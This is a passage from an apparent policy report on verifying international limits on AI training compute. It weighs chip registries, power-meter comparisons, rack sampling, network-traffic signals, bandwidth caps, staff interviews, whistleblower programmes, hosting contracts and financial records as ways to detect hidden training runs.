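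"Trace" here means a statistical estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported spending on buildings and equipment. The inputs can differ considerably. Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's H100-generation chips that year, but the research firm Omdia later estimated that it had bought 224,000. The difference may only mean that Meta changed its plans, but 116,000 such chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in two and a half days.

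A verifier also can't tell from an owner's name where the chips are or who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, and that chips may be delivered to a server manufacturer well before they reach a data centre. Its estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million H100-class chips could perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days.

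Customs records could help narrow down where the chips went. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's imports of AI chips with what its declared sites need. If customs recorded 50,000 chips entering a region whose declared sites hold 30,000, the verifier would have 20,000 to look for. This requires accurate customs forms. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro, with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

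### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would replace these estimates with a list. It would record each chip's serial number when the chip leaves the factory and update the entry whenever the owner or location changes. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, seven of which include a location registry. They consider a registry feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. However, the registry would be incomplete at first because it would rely on owners to declare chips already sold.

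A location check tests whether a chip is near its registered location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through optical fibre. This can detect some chips that have moved to another country, but it can't identify the building a chip is in. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated such checks on H100s.

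No US law requires chip tracking yet. The proposed Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department set rules to detect diverted chips, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the approved version would make manufacturers report unauthorised movements and changes of user, but wouldn't force them to add tracking technology. It was still a bill in mid-November, according to t3n's *Kann Nvidia KI-Chips orten?* (2026). The bill is meant to enforce export controls, so a chip that stayed with its approved owner would comply whether it was training a model or serving customers.

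### What an inventory can settle

Suppose inspectors enter a site and list every chip. How much they learn depends on the declared use.

If an operator says its site only mines Bitcoin, a single hall of H100s refutes the claim, but inspectors still don't know what the H100s are for. The operator may have started renting them out and failed to update its declaration.

Finding data-centre chips with fast links between them at a declared rendering farm is strong evidence of a hidden training run, but not proof. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of honest rendering farms have such linked chips, as do 95% of those that hide a training run. If 0.5% of declared rendering farms hide a run, finding these chips raises the probability of one to about 9%. Finding graphics cards with slow links instead would lower it to about 0.03%.

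For an inference service, a chip inventory barely changes the probability of a hidden training run. If 95% of honest services and 99% of those hiding a training run have linked data-centre chips, finding such chips raises that probability from 0.5% to 0.52%. The inventory is still worth having because it sets an upper limit on how much computing the site could have done, and the verifier can compare it with electricity meter readings.

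### Comparing the inventory with the meter

A site's declared chips should account for its electricity use. The expected load is

number of chips × measured draw per chip × other computing equipment × cooling and power losses

Suppose an operator declares 20,000 H100s, all of them busy. Measurements by Newkirk and colleagues, described earlier, imply that each chip draws at most 0.97 kW, including its share of the server. Epoch AI adds 14% for computing equipment outside the AI servers. It then multiplies the total by 1.2 at hyperscale sites and 1.4 elsewhere to account for cooling and power losses at peak load.

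20,000 × 0.97 kW × 1.14 × 1.2 = 26.5 MW

20,000 × 0.97 kW × 1.14 × 1.4 = 31.0 MW

If the meter reads 31 MW, the site may have inefficient cooling and no hidden chips, or it may have efficient cooling and 4.4 MW of undeclared load. That load could power about 3,300 more chips, which could perform 10^25 FLOP in 87 days. A separate meter on the cooling equipment would show which explanation is right.

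The comparison also has to use the power the chips actually drew, not their maximum. Epoch AI says large AI data centres typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity. If the declared chips in the example averaged 70%, they would account for only 18.6 MW. A verifier who assumed full use would accept a reading of 26.5 MW and overlook the 7.9 MW difference, which could supply about 6,000 busy chips.

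The smallest gap that matters depends on the rule's compute limit. On these assumptions, about 800 chips drawing 1.05 MW could reach 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is 4% of the load in the example, which careful metering might detect, but only 0.1% of the load at a 1,000 MW site. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the gap would be about 10.5 MW, or 1% of the load at the 1,000 MW site.

Even a perfect match shows only that the site has no large undeclared load. The totals would still agree if all the declared chips were training a model.

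### How many racks to open

Inspectors don't have to open every rack, for the same reason that they don't have to probe every chip. If 5% of the racks in a large site contain undeclared hardware, the chance that n randomly chosen racks all match the declaration is 0.95^n. For 95% confidence, this has to be no more than 5%:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.95) = 58.4, so they need 59 racks

The sample size depends on the share of undeclared racks and very little on the size of the site. A site with 1,000 racks would need a sample of 57, and one with 100 racks would need 45. The table gives the sample size for other shares at a large site. The last column assumes a site with 100,000 H100-class chips, spread evenly over the racks.

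| Undeclared share | Racks for 95% confidence | Racks for 99% confidence | Time for the undeclared chips to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 29 days |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 58 days |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 289 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 8 years |

If the limit is 10^25 FLOP a year, even 1% of the chips at a site of this size could break it. Inspectors would need to open about 300 racks, so a sample of 59 is too small.

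The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of racks. Racks in a room left off the list can't be selected, so the inspectors should first compare the building's floor plan and power circuits with the declaration. The calculation also assumes that the inspectors choose the racks themselves, that nobody changes the contents before they arrive, and that they always recognise undeclared hardware.

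The calculation also assumes that the racks draw similar amounts of power. AI racks can draw ten times as much as a shelf of mining machines, so 5% of a mine's load might be in only 0.5% of its racks. Inspectors choosing racks at random would need to check about 600 to find one of those. If they instead choose racks in proportion to the power each one draws, 59 checks are enough again.

Even at an honest site, some racks may differ from the records because of repairs or clerical errors. If 1% of them do, a sample of 59 racks has a 45% chance of including at least one. Inspectors therefore need a rule for resolving mismatches before they treat one as a violation, such as checking whether the chip's serial number appears in the purchase records.

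### Secrecy, security and false records

Operators and governments have good reasons to object to inspections. The layout of an AI cluster can be a trade secret, and a visitor might plant a device or learn where the building is vulnerable. Harack and colleagues call the general problem a trade-off between transparency and security, because the openness that proves compliance may also make a state less safe. They regard this trade-off as the main political obstacle to some AI agreements.

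Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to check that no unauthorised training is taking place, but not enough to learn exactly what tasks the computers perform. As a precedent, they cite the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which allowed 18 inspections a year for narrowly defined tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile. Counting chips is a similarly narrow task, though it reveals how much computing power an operator has, which a military site may want to hide. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors have less reason to visit those sites.

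Harack and colleagues propose checking confidential code or data in a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have verified. It could analyse an operator's records without revealing them to the other side. The proposal also requires special monitoring hardware at the sites being checked. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort.

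False records are a problem even when the operator grants access. Wasil and colleagues list altered logs and hidden hardware among the ways to defeat an inspection, and recommend combining methods so that each covers the others' weaknesses. For this to work, the records should come from different parties. Inspectors could, for example, compare a manufacturer's shipping list and a utility's meter readings with their own count.

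Inspectors could also use seals to avoid recounting every chip at each visit. Wasil and colleagues describe the numbered seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on containers of nuclear material, which show at the next visit whether anyone has opened them. Similar seals could go on racks, but chips and cables fail, and technicians would have to break the seals to replace them. A large data centre would therefore need an inspector on site or a reliable record of every repair.

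## Network traffic inside and outside the site

An inventory can show that a site has chips suitable for training, but not whether thousands of them are working on one job. Network traffic inside the site can provide more direct evidence of this, because chips that train a large model together have to keep exchanging results. Traffic across the site's boundary can also show whether a declared cryptocurrency mine is communicating with a mining pool, or whether a declared inference service is communicating with customers.

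### What each use sends

| Use | Inside the site | Across the site's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mining | Almost nothing between machines | Short messages to and from a pool, day and night |
| Rendering | Scene files to each machine, finished frames back | Scenes in, frames out |
| Inference | Heavy traffic among the chips that share one copy of the model | Many short requests in and replies out |
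| Scientific simulation | Constant exchanges between chips with neighbouring cells | Occasional large result files |
| Training | Repeated exchange of updates among all copies of the model | Training data in and a finished model out, with little in between |

A mine needs very little bandwidth. If each of the 17,000 machines in the earlier 100 MW example exchanges 100 bytes a second with its pool, the whole mine uses about 14 megabits per second (Mb/s), less than many home connections provide. A rendering farm needs more. The film in the earlier example has 144,000 frames, each rendered ten times. At 53 megabytes a frame, the output totals 76 TB, an average of about 590 Mb/s over the 12 days that a 10 MW farm would take. These figures are rough estimates.

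### Training updates compared with text

Training and inference differ most in how much data separate copies of a model have to exchange. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, each update takes two bytes per parameter, and the copies exchange updates every ten seconds. Each copy then has to send

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 GB

200 GB × 8 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 160 gigabits per second (Gb/s)

and receive about as much. An inference service that produces a million text tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends

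1,000,000 × 4 bytes × 8 bits = 32 Mb/s

which is 5,000 times less.

The gap is smaller in practice because chatbots usually send their answers one token at a time. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates that this adds about 200 bytes of overhead to each token. The service would then send 1.6 Gb/s, a hundredth of the training traffic. A video service could match the training traffic, since streaming to 32,000 viewers at 5 Mb/s each would take 160 Gb/s.

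Training can also require less communication. Each copy can train alone for many steps before the copies combine their results, and software can compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart cite experiments in which a model with 150 million parameters did about as well as usual when its copies communicated only every 500 steps. A model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse than usual when its copies communicated every 125 steps. Another group compressed updates 117-fold without hurting performance, though only in fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart guess that the two methods together could cut communication 10,000-fold. That would reduce the 160 Gb/s to 16 Mb/s, half of what the text service sends.

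Their own example leaves a wider gap. It uses Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, trained on groups of 128 chips. In training, each group would have to send 131 GB of updates a second and receive as much. In inference, it would receive about 85 KB of text a second while reading prompts and send about 17 KB a second while writing answers. After the 10,000-fold reduction, training still needs about 150 times as much bandwidth as the incoming text. The gap is wider because the model is larger than the one in the first example and each group reads only 40,000 tokens a second. How well bandwidth separates training from inference therefore depends heavily on the model and on how fast the service runs.

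### What an outside observer can learn

An internet carrier can see the capacity of a site's connections and how much data they carry, when, and to which addresses. Encryption hides the content of the data but not these facts. A foreign verifier would need help from the carrier or an intelligence agency to get them.

Link capacity is weak evidence because two ordinary links could handle the training traffic in the first example. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 Gb/s.

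The volume of data is more useful for checking a declared inference service. The 50 MW chatbot site in the earlier example would produce between 4.3 million and 43 million tokens a second, or about 7 to 70 Gb/s with packaging. If the site sends bare tokens to another of the company's buildings for packaging, the traffic could be as little as 0.14 Gb/s. Outgoing traffic much lower than that would be hard to reconcile with the declared service.

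The timing of network traffic may also be a better test of live inference than the timing of power use. A service's power can stay nearly flat while its requests rise and fall over the day. Outgoing traffic should follow the requests, even if batch work keeps the chips busy all night.

Traffic destinations have already helped authorities find cryptocurrency mines. In October 2021, the news site Forkast reported that regulators in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had identified 4,502 internet addresses involved in mining and about 137 Mb/s of outgoing traffic related to mining pools. That is about 30 kilobits per second for each address, far too little for its volume to attract attention. The Block's *China's Zhejiang busts GPU miners earning crypto in government agencies* (2021) reports that officials in neighbouring Zhejiang screened nearly 4,700 addresses and traced 184 of them to 77 public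 bodies. Fortune (2021) explains that investigators can use a mine's connection to a pool to find the mine's physical location, and then its electricity account.

These results are real, but the regulators did not say how many mines they missed. They were also looking for undeclared mining, whereas a verifier at a declared mine wants to know whether mining accounts for the whole load. Contact with a pool shows only that some mining takes place. Pools usually adjust the difficulty of the near misses so that each member reports at a steady rate, so the amount of traffic is a poor measure of the amount of hashing.

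Incoming traffic could help distinguish reinforcement learning from an ordinary chatbot service. In reinforcement learning, some sites only run inference and send the results elsewhere for training. Such a site needs a fresh copy of the model after each round of updates. If it receives a 200 GB model every ten minutes, its incoming traffic averages 2.7 Gb/s. An ordinary chatbot service receives a new model much less often.

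An outside observer learns least from network traffic when a site trains a model entirely by itself, because the model updates never leave the building. Light traffic to and from the site counts against a claim that it serves the public, but is normal for a supercomputer running a long simulation.

### What internal traffic can show

A monitor on the links between servers can detect which chips communicate with each other. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes software that does this on a production platform with tens of thousands of GPUs. It uses flow records, which list the machines that exchanged data but not the data itself. The software groups machines that communicate, then uses a map of the network to merge groups that belong to the same job. It infers how the developers divided the model among the chips from the communication pattern within each job, and reconstructs the training steps from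 the timing.

These measurements are evidence that traffic patterns reveal the structure of a training run. However, the platform exists for training, and its operator wanted the software to work. The result doesn't show whether the same method could tell training from a large simulation, or work against an operator that wanted to hide its workload.

Coarser traffic records show much less. On the AI supercomputer described in *SAKURAONE* (2026), the network switches counted bytes, but the researchers could not assign the totals to individual jobs. The counters were also read only once a minute, which smooths out the bursts within each training step. A verifier would therefore need flow records or counters read much more often.

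Scher and Thiergart rate several ways to use network signals. The ratings are their own judgement, based on existing research and discussions with experts.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use bandwidth between servers to tell training from inference | High | Under 1 year | Training may come to need less communication |
| Limit bandwidth between groups of chips with network equipment | High | 1–2 years | Inspectors must rule out other connections |
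| Build the limits into the chips | Medium | 3–5 years | Operators need new hardware |
| Use traffic within a server to identify the work | Medium | Under 1 year | Training and inference both use these links heavily |

Traffic within a server is probably not a useful way to separate training from inference. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so the chips in a server have to exchange intermediate results whether they are training the model or running it. Traffic between separate copies of the model differs more clearly, because the copies have to share updates in training but can work independently in inference.

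### Network taps and the six layers

A network tap copies data as it passes along a link, so it can provide evidence about the content of the work as well as the volume. Taps are one of six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps
3. external sensors, such as power meters
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
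6. national intelligence

Each layer is meant to detect violations largely without the others, so that one failure does not defeat the whole system. Taps, like external sensors, could go on existing chips. The scheme draws on published research and 18 expert interviews, but engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of its parts.

Taps on the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but those links carry terabytes a second and use proprietary hardware that manufacturers would have to redesign. The links between servers, which carry around 100 GB a second, would be easier to tap. Even there, one tap would fill a 1 TB drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. Trusted computers would then re-run parts of the declared work and check the results against the samples.

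If this worked, it could distinguish a climate simulation from a training run even when their power readings have the same rhythm, because the two exchange different data. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls it an unsolved problem to prove from samples that a cluster ran only the declared work.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement, with taps only on the links between the site and the outside world. A device hashes all data that enters or leaves and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the original data. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the operator must give the matching data to a secure facility, which checks that data against the declared work. As with the rack inspections, a few thousand random checks would probably find a false record even if only 0.1% of the records were false.

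This would greatly improve the token count for an inference service, because it would cover the tokens that left the site as well as those the chips produced. It would not detect training inside the site, but it is meant to make it hard to take the resulting model out unnoticed.

So far the device exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, and a single 100 Gb/s link is roughly 2,600 times as fast. Cankaya and colleagues note that existing network equipment does similar work at full speed, and they expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months to build. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stresses that taps have to catch all or almost all communication with the AI chips. Inspectors would therefore have to guard against hidden connections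 as well as protect the taps.

Encryption complicates both kinds of tap. A tap at the edge of the site could sit just after the point where the operator decrypts incoming traffic, or it could hash the encrypted data while the operator stores the keys for later checks. Some AI chips can also encrypt the data they send each other. The operator would then have to give the keys to the trusted computers or switch the encryption off, which might make the site less secure.

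Customer privacy is harder to protect because the operator has to keep prompts and answers for as long as the agreement requires. A service that sends a million packaged tokens a second would store about 18 TB of answers a day. The verifier would see only hashes, but a thief or the operator's own government might gain access to the stored conversations.

### Limiting bandwidth between groups of chips

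A verifier could restrict the traffic instead of interpreting it. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a large model for customers, but the groups could not exchange updates fast enough to train one together.

They derive a limit from the Llama example, in which training needs 13.1 MB a second per group after the 10,000-fold reduction. A limit of 1 Mb/s in each direction, or 0.125 MB a second, would make the exchange about 100 times slower and still allow 85 KB a second of incoming text. They also consider training in which each group holds different layers of one very large model. Even if compression helped by a factor of 100, this training would process text about 2,000 times more slowly than Meta's did.

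At 1 Mb/s, loading the Llama model into a group would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 400 Gb/s, loading takes about 16 seconds. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch's position without seeing any code.

The suggested limit looks too tight for an efficient modern service. At the rate DeepSeek reported, 128 chips would produce about 140,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, as in the Llama calculation, that is 2.4 Mb/s. Adding 200 bytes of packaging per token raises it to 225 Mb/s, more than the 105 Mb/s that reduced-communication training would need. The operator would have to add the packaging outside the slow link. Otherwise, the limit would have to be so high that it no longer prevented training. Scher and Thiergart present their figure only as an illustration.

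A bandwidth limit would hinder other honest work too. A link of 1 Mb/s can't carry even one high-definition video stream, so groups that generate video would need an exemption and closer oversight. MIRI points out that some services read prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another, which requires fast transfers between them. A limit would have to treat the two groups as one unit.

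The effect of a slower network on performance also varies from job to job. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) modelled training and inference on up to 4,096 GPUs, using recordings of real workloads. They found that slowing the network made little difference within some ranges but reduced performance sharply at certain points, and that these ranges and points differed substantially between workloads. A single limit for every site would therefore be hard to justify.

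Bandwidth limits also have less effect on reinforcement learning. In the Reflection run described earlier, about four-fifths of the chips ran inference, so a limit designed to permit inference would let most of that work continue.

### Training spread over several sites

Developers can also train one model at several sites, which weakens any test applied to one site at a time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and that Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 km apart.

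Epoch AI also modelled a much larger run, using 10 GW across 23 sites joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Each site would process its share of the data for about five seconds, then exchange updates in under a quarter of a second. These exchanges would need links of 6 million Gb/s between neighbouring sites, but the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site.

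Links of that size require new fibre and equipment that would be hard to hide. Smaller models need less conspicuous links. If the 100-billion-parameter model in the first example also had to finish each exchange within 5% of its computing time, it would need 3,200 Gb/s. If the chips keep computing during the exchange, 160 Gb/s is enough, and with the reduced-communication methods an ordinary internet connection might work.

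Spreading a run across several sites also lowers the minimum load calculated earlier for each site. A 1 MW site with H100-class chips needs 289 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, but ten such sites working together need about 29, and each draws no more power than a large hotel. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart think verifiers may have to monitor data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

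Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because multiple sites are harder to coordinate and more prone to network failures. But an operator trying to evade a limit might accept those drawbacks. A verifier should therefore ask operators to declare any dedicated links between their sites, check their declarations with the companies that lease the fibre, and apply the FLOP limit to the connected sites as a group.

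## Staffing, customer contracts and accounts

Meters and inspections can establish what hardware a site has and how it behaves. To find out who uses the machines, who pays for them and why, a verifier has to question people and read contracts and accounts. This matters most at inference services, rental companies and supercomputers, where a chip inventory does little to confirm or rule out an innocent explanation.

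### Who works at the site

The number of people at a site depends more on the building than on the computing. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five employees. If a 100 MW site always has two guards, an electrician and a cooling engineer on duty, it needs about 20 people for those posts whether it mines Bitcoin or trains models.

Repairs may add only a few more employees. If 2% of the machines at each site need hands-on work each month, the 100 MW mine in the earlier example needs 340 repairs, and a technician who does five a day can complete about 100 a month. An AI site of the same size has roughly 12,500 eight-chip servers and needs 250 repairs. If each takes half a day, a technician can complete about 40 a month. On these invented figures, the mine has about 23 employees and the AI site about 26, too small a difference to distinguish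 them by headcount.

The skills differ more than the numbers, but many of the most revealing jobs are not at the site.

| Declared use | Mostly on site | Can work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | Electricians, machine repairers | Electricity buyers, finance staff |
| Rendering farm | A few system administrators | Artists, production staff |
| Scientific supercomputer | System administrators, some user support | Scientists at many institutions |
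| Inference service | Server and network technicians | Software engineers, sales and customer support |
| Training cluster | Server and network technicians | AI researchers, data and software engineers |

An inference service and a training cluster need the same kinds of technicians. Researchers start and monitor training runs remotely, often from another city, and may never visit the site if their employer rents its chips. The site's staff can therefore say a lot about the hardware but very little about what it is used for.

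A verifier can learn more from the staff whom the operator and its customers employ away from the site. For example, a company that declares cryptocurrency mining as its only business should be able to explain why it is advertising for engineers who have trained models on thousands of chips. It may be moving into AI hosting, as many miners have.

Contributor lists roughly indicate how many people work on a large model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers define "contributor" differently, and the lists probably leave out most data-centre and supplier staff. They also cover much more than the training run, so a team that only trained a model could be much smaller.

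Tracking specialists is more practical when there are few of them. An operator would probably need experts in hardware security to defeat monitoring devices built into or attached to the chips. One academic interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that there are 100 to 200 such experts in the United States, and another estimated that there are 200 or more in Europe. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading ones and give each a chance to report. Far more people can train models, and they change jobs often, so a move by one of them is at most a reason to ask questions.

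### Interviews and whistleblowers

Different employees know about different kinds of violation. A maintenance worker might know of a room missing from the declared floor plan, a researcher might know of a model missing from the declared list, and finance staff may know who really pays for the chips.

An interview can be useful even if the employee doesn't know that anything is wrong. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees read the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work, on a computer that both sides supervise. The employees then tell the verifier whether those parts are accurate. The two sides would agree on the questions in advance so that the interviews aren't used to collect trade secrets.

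An employer that is hiding something might watch its staff or block their messages, so the proposal is that it regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the verifier controls. If they all go and every visit lasts equally long, a whistleblower doesn't stand out. The verifier would check the staff list against publications and social media, and could test whether people have the knowledge their jobs require. Some suppliers have around 100,000 employees, so only the most relevant employees could be included, and the verifier might miss someone with useful information.

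The value of all this depends heavily on how many people are involved. If each of GPT-4's 287 contributors had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be

1 − 0.99^287 = 94%

For a team of 20, it would be 18%. In practice, the chances are not independent, because colleagues tend to share loyalties and fears. Many contributors also might not realise that a run broke a rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore calls the effectiveness of whistleblowing and interviews unclear. It also predicts that AI will take over some of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to ask.

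Whistleblower programmes for AI treaties are still only proposals, but similar programmes work in finance. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. Three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. Rewards could encourage false accusations, so a verifier should pay only after independently confirming a report. Employees in a state that regards such reports as treason would also face a much greater risk than bankers in New York.

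### What a hosting contract can show

A contract for AI computing usually specifies how many chips the customer gets, for how long and with what guarantees. Some of these terms suit one use better than another.

| Term | What it suggests | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of chips reserved as one linked block | Training or a large simulation | Inference customers may buy the same blocks |
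| A length of a few months | A single training run | Research projects and temporary demand can be equally short |
| Guaranteed response times | Live inference | The customer may train models when demand is low |
| The provider may interrupt the work | Rendering or batch inference | Some of the inference in reinforcement learning can also tolerate this |
| A named end user | Whom to question | The user may be working for someone else |

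Seferis and Fist estimate that a large training run typically lasts about 100 days. A contract of that length for a single linked block of chips would fit training well, but large customers often sign for much longer. IREN's contract with Microsoft, for example, covers 200 MW for five years. H100-class chips drawing that much power could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half. Microsoft could use the chips to train models, serve customers or rent capacity to another company, and neither the size nor the length of the contract does much to narrow those possibilities.

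The end user can also be hard to identify from outside. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The deal covered 32 of Nvidia's GB200 systems and was worth about $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found this customer. If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the whole order could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days. A verifier might have traced the chips to an Indonesian company through sales records, but would have needed the rental contract to identify INF Tech.

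Even the operator may not know who ultimately uses its computers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may now need information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not entitle them to. New contracts could require each tenant to supply the declarations of use described earlier, and to impose the same requirement on anyone who rents from it.

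### Comparing electricity, computing hours and revenue

Comparing a rental company's invoices with its electricity meter can reveal busy chips that nobody has rented, as in the earlier example. Adding prices and payments shows whether the company's accounts would reveal the same gap. Suppose the company has 10,000 H100s that each draw 1.16 kW when busy, including cooling. If all of them are busy for a 30-day month, they use 8.35 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour, and the company charges $2.50 for each chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour). The verifier finds these records:

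| Record | Amount | Chip-hours it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bill | 8.35 GWh, or $501,000 | 7.20 million |
| Customer invoices | 5.04 million chip-hours | 5.04 million |
| Payments received | $12.6 million | 5.04 million |
| Unexplained | | 2.16 million (30%) |

The invoices match the payments, so an ordinary financial check would find nothing wrong. A gap appears only when the verifier compares the invoices with electricity use. It is equivalent to 3,000 chips working all month without a paying customer, and those chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 96 days.

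The gap is less clear in the energy figures, because unsold chips also draw some power. If an idle chip draws 0.35 kW, the site should have used

(7,000 × 1.16 + 3,000 × 0.35) kW × 720 hours = 6.60 GWh

The bill is 1.75 GWh higher, a difference equal to 21% of the total billed. Inefficient cooling could explain nearly two-thirds of that difference if cooling and power losses added 40% to the computers' draw instead of the 20% assumed here. A separate meter on the cooling equipment would show whether cooling is the cause.

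The company might also have given free trials, tested new machines or used the chips for its own projects, all of which should leave records. Electricity spending is a poor guide because the unexplained 30% costs only about $150,000 a month, which could easily go unnoticed in a large company's accounts. The missing sales are worth $5.4 million, and a business that repeatedly gives up that much income should be able to explain why.

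Invoices normally cover the chips a customer has reserved, whether or not the customer uses them. So even if all the records agree, they show only that someone paid for the capacity.

### When the customer belongs to the owner

An affiliated customer can remove the gap. If the rental company's parent buys the remaining 2.16 million chip-hours for $5.4 million, the invoices rise to 7.20 million chip-hours, the payments rise to $18 million, and all the records agree. The parent can recover the money as a dividend or pay it back into the company as an investment, so the arrangement may cost the group almost nothing.

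Such sales are common and usually innocent, since many companies run their data centres through a subsidiary. The verifier therefore has to ask what the parent did with the computing. The whole group's accounts can help, because they leave out sales between its own companies. In this example they would show only the $12.6 million from outside customers. However, those accounts may not cover an affiliate in which the group owns a minority stake.

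A state-owned site doesn't need customers. A ministry can cover the site's costs from its budget, supply electricity below cost or classify the spending. A legitimate national supercomputer may have no revenue, so its allocations of computing time are better evidence than its accounts.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats financial audits as a supplement to stronger methods because an operator can forge documents, although forgery is harder when employees can report it. It also suggests asking whether the spending makes sense. For example, a major AI company that claimed to use $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations would need to explain why.

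Banks could provide records that the operator doesn't control. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag unusually large purchases of AI hardware, as they already flag suspicious transactions under money-laundering rules. One suspicious-transaction report to the US authorities helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of over $100 million. Flagging hardware purchases would work better for finding undeclared chips than for testing what a declared site does with its chips.

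### Adding up one customer's work across providers

A regulator that looks at one cloud provider at a time could miss a training run that uses several. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 proposal by Lennart Heim and colleagues, would have cloud providers keep records of large customers and help regulators check them. Seferis and Fist build on it with a method for adding up a customer's jobs:

1. Each provider identifies its customers and reports their large jobs to a central body, under a code instead of a name.
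2. The central body collects all of one customer's jobs that are, or could be, training.
3. It adds up the FLOP of jobs that ran one after another.
4. It does the same for jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
5. It combines the two groups, and refers the customer for inspection if any total exceeds the legal threshold or if the computing took place faster than a set rate.

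For example, a developer might move a long run through three providers in turn, using 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each. Each provider would see less than 10^26 FLOP, but the total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

Seferis and Fist would set the rate so low that training a frontier model would take three to four years. Using 10^26 FLOP over three years requires about 10^18 FLOP per second, the theoretical speed of roughly 1,060 H100s. Many honest customers would exceed this rate, as they would the limits on individual jobs.

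The method could fail if separate jobs can train parts of a model while exchanging almost no data. It also requires each customer to have the same code at every provider, so providers must know when two companies have the same owner. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers could host the largest runs. That may be reasonable for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but about 800 H100-class chips can reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, and many more companies can rent out 800 chips. The central body would also need providers in rival countries to report to it, which Seferis and Fist regard as the main obstacle.

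### What US law requires

Seferis and Fist appear to overstate US law when they say that cloud providers already have to verify who their customers are. The Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would have made US cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it does not appear to have issued a final version. According to the National Law Review, providers would also have had to identify any person who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. President Trump later revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the 2023 order on AI.

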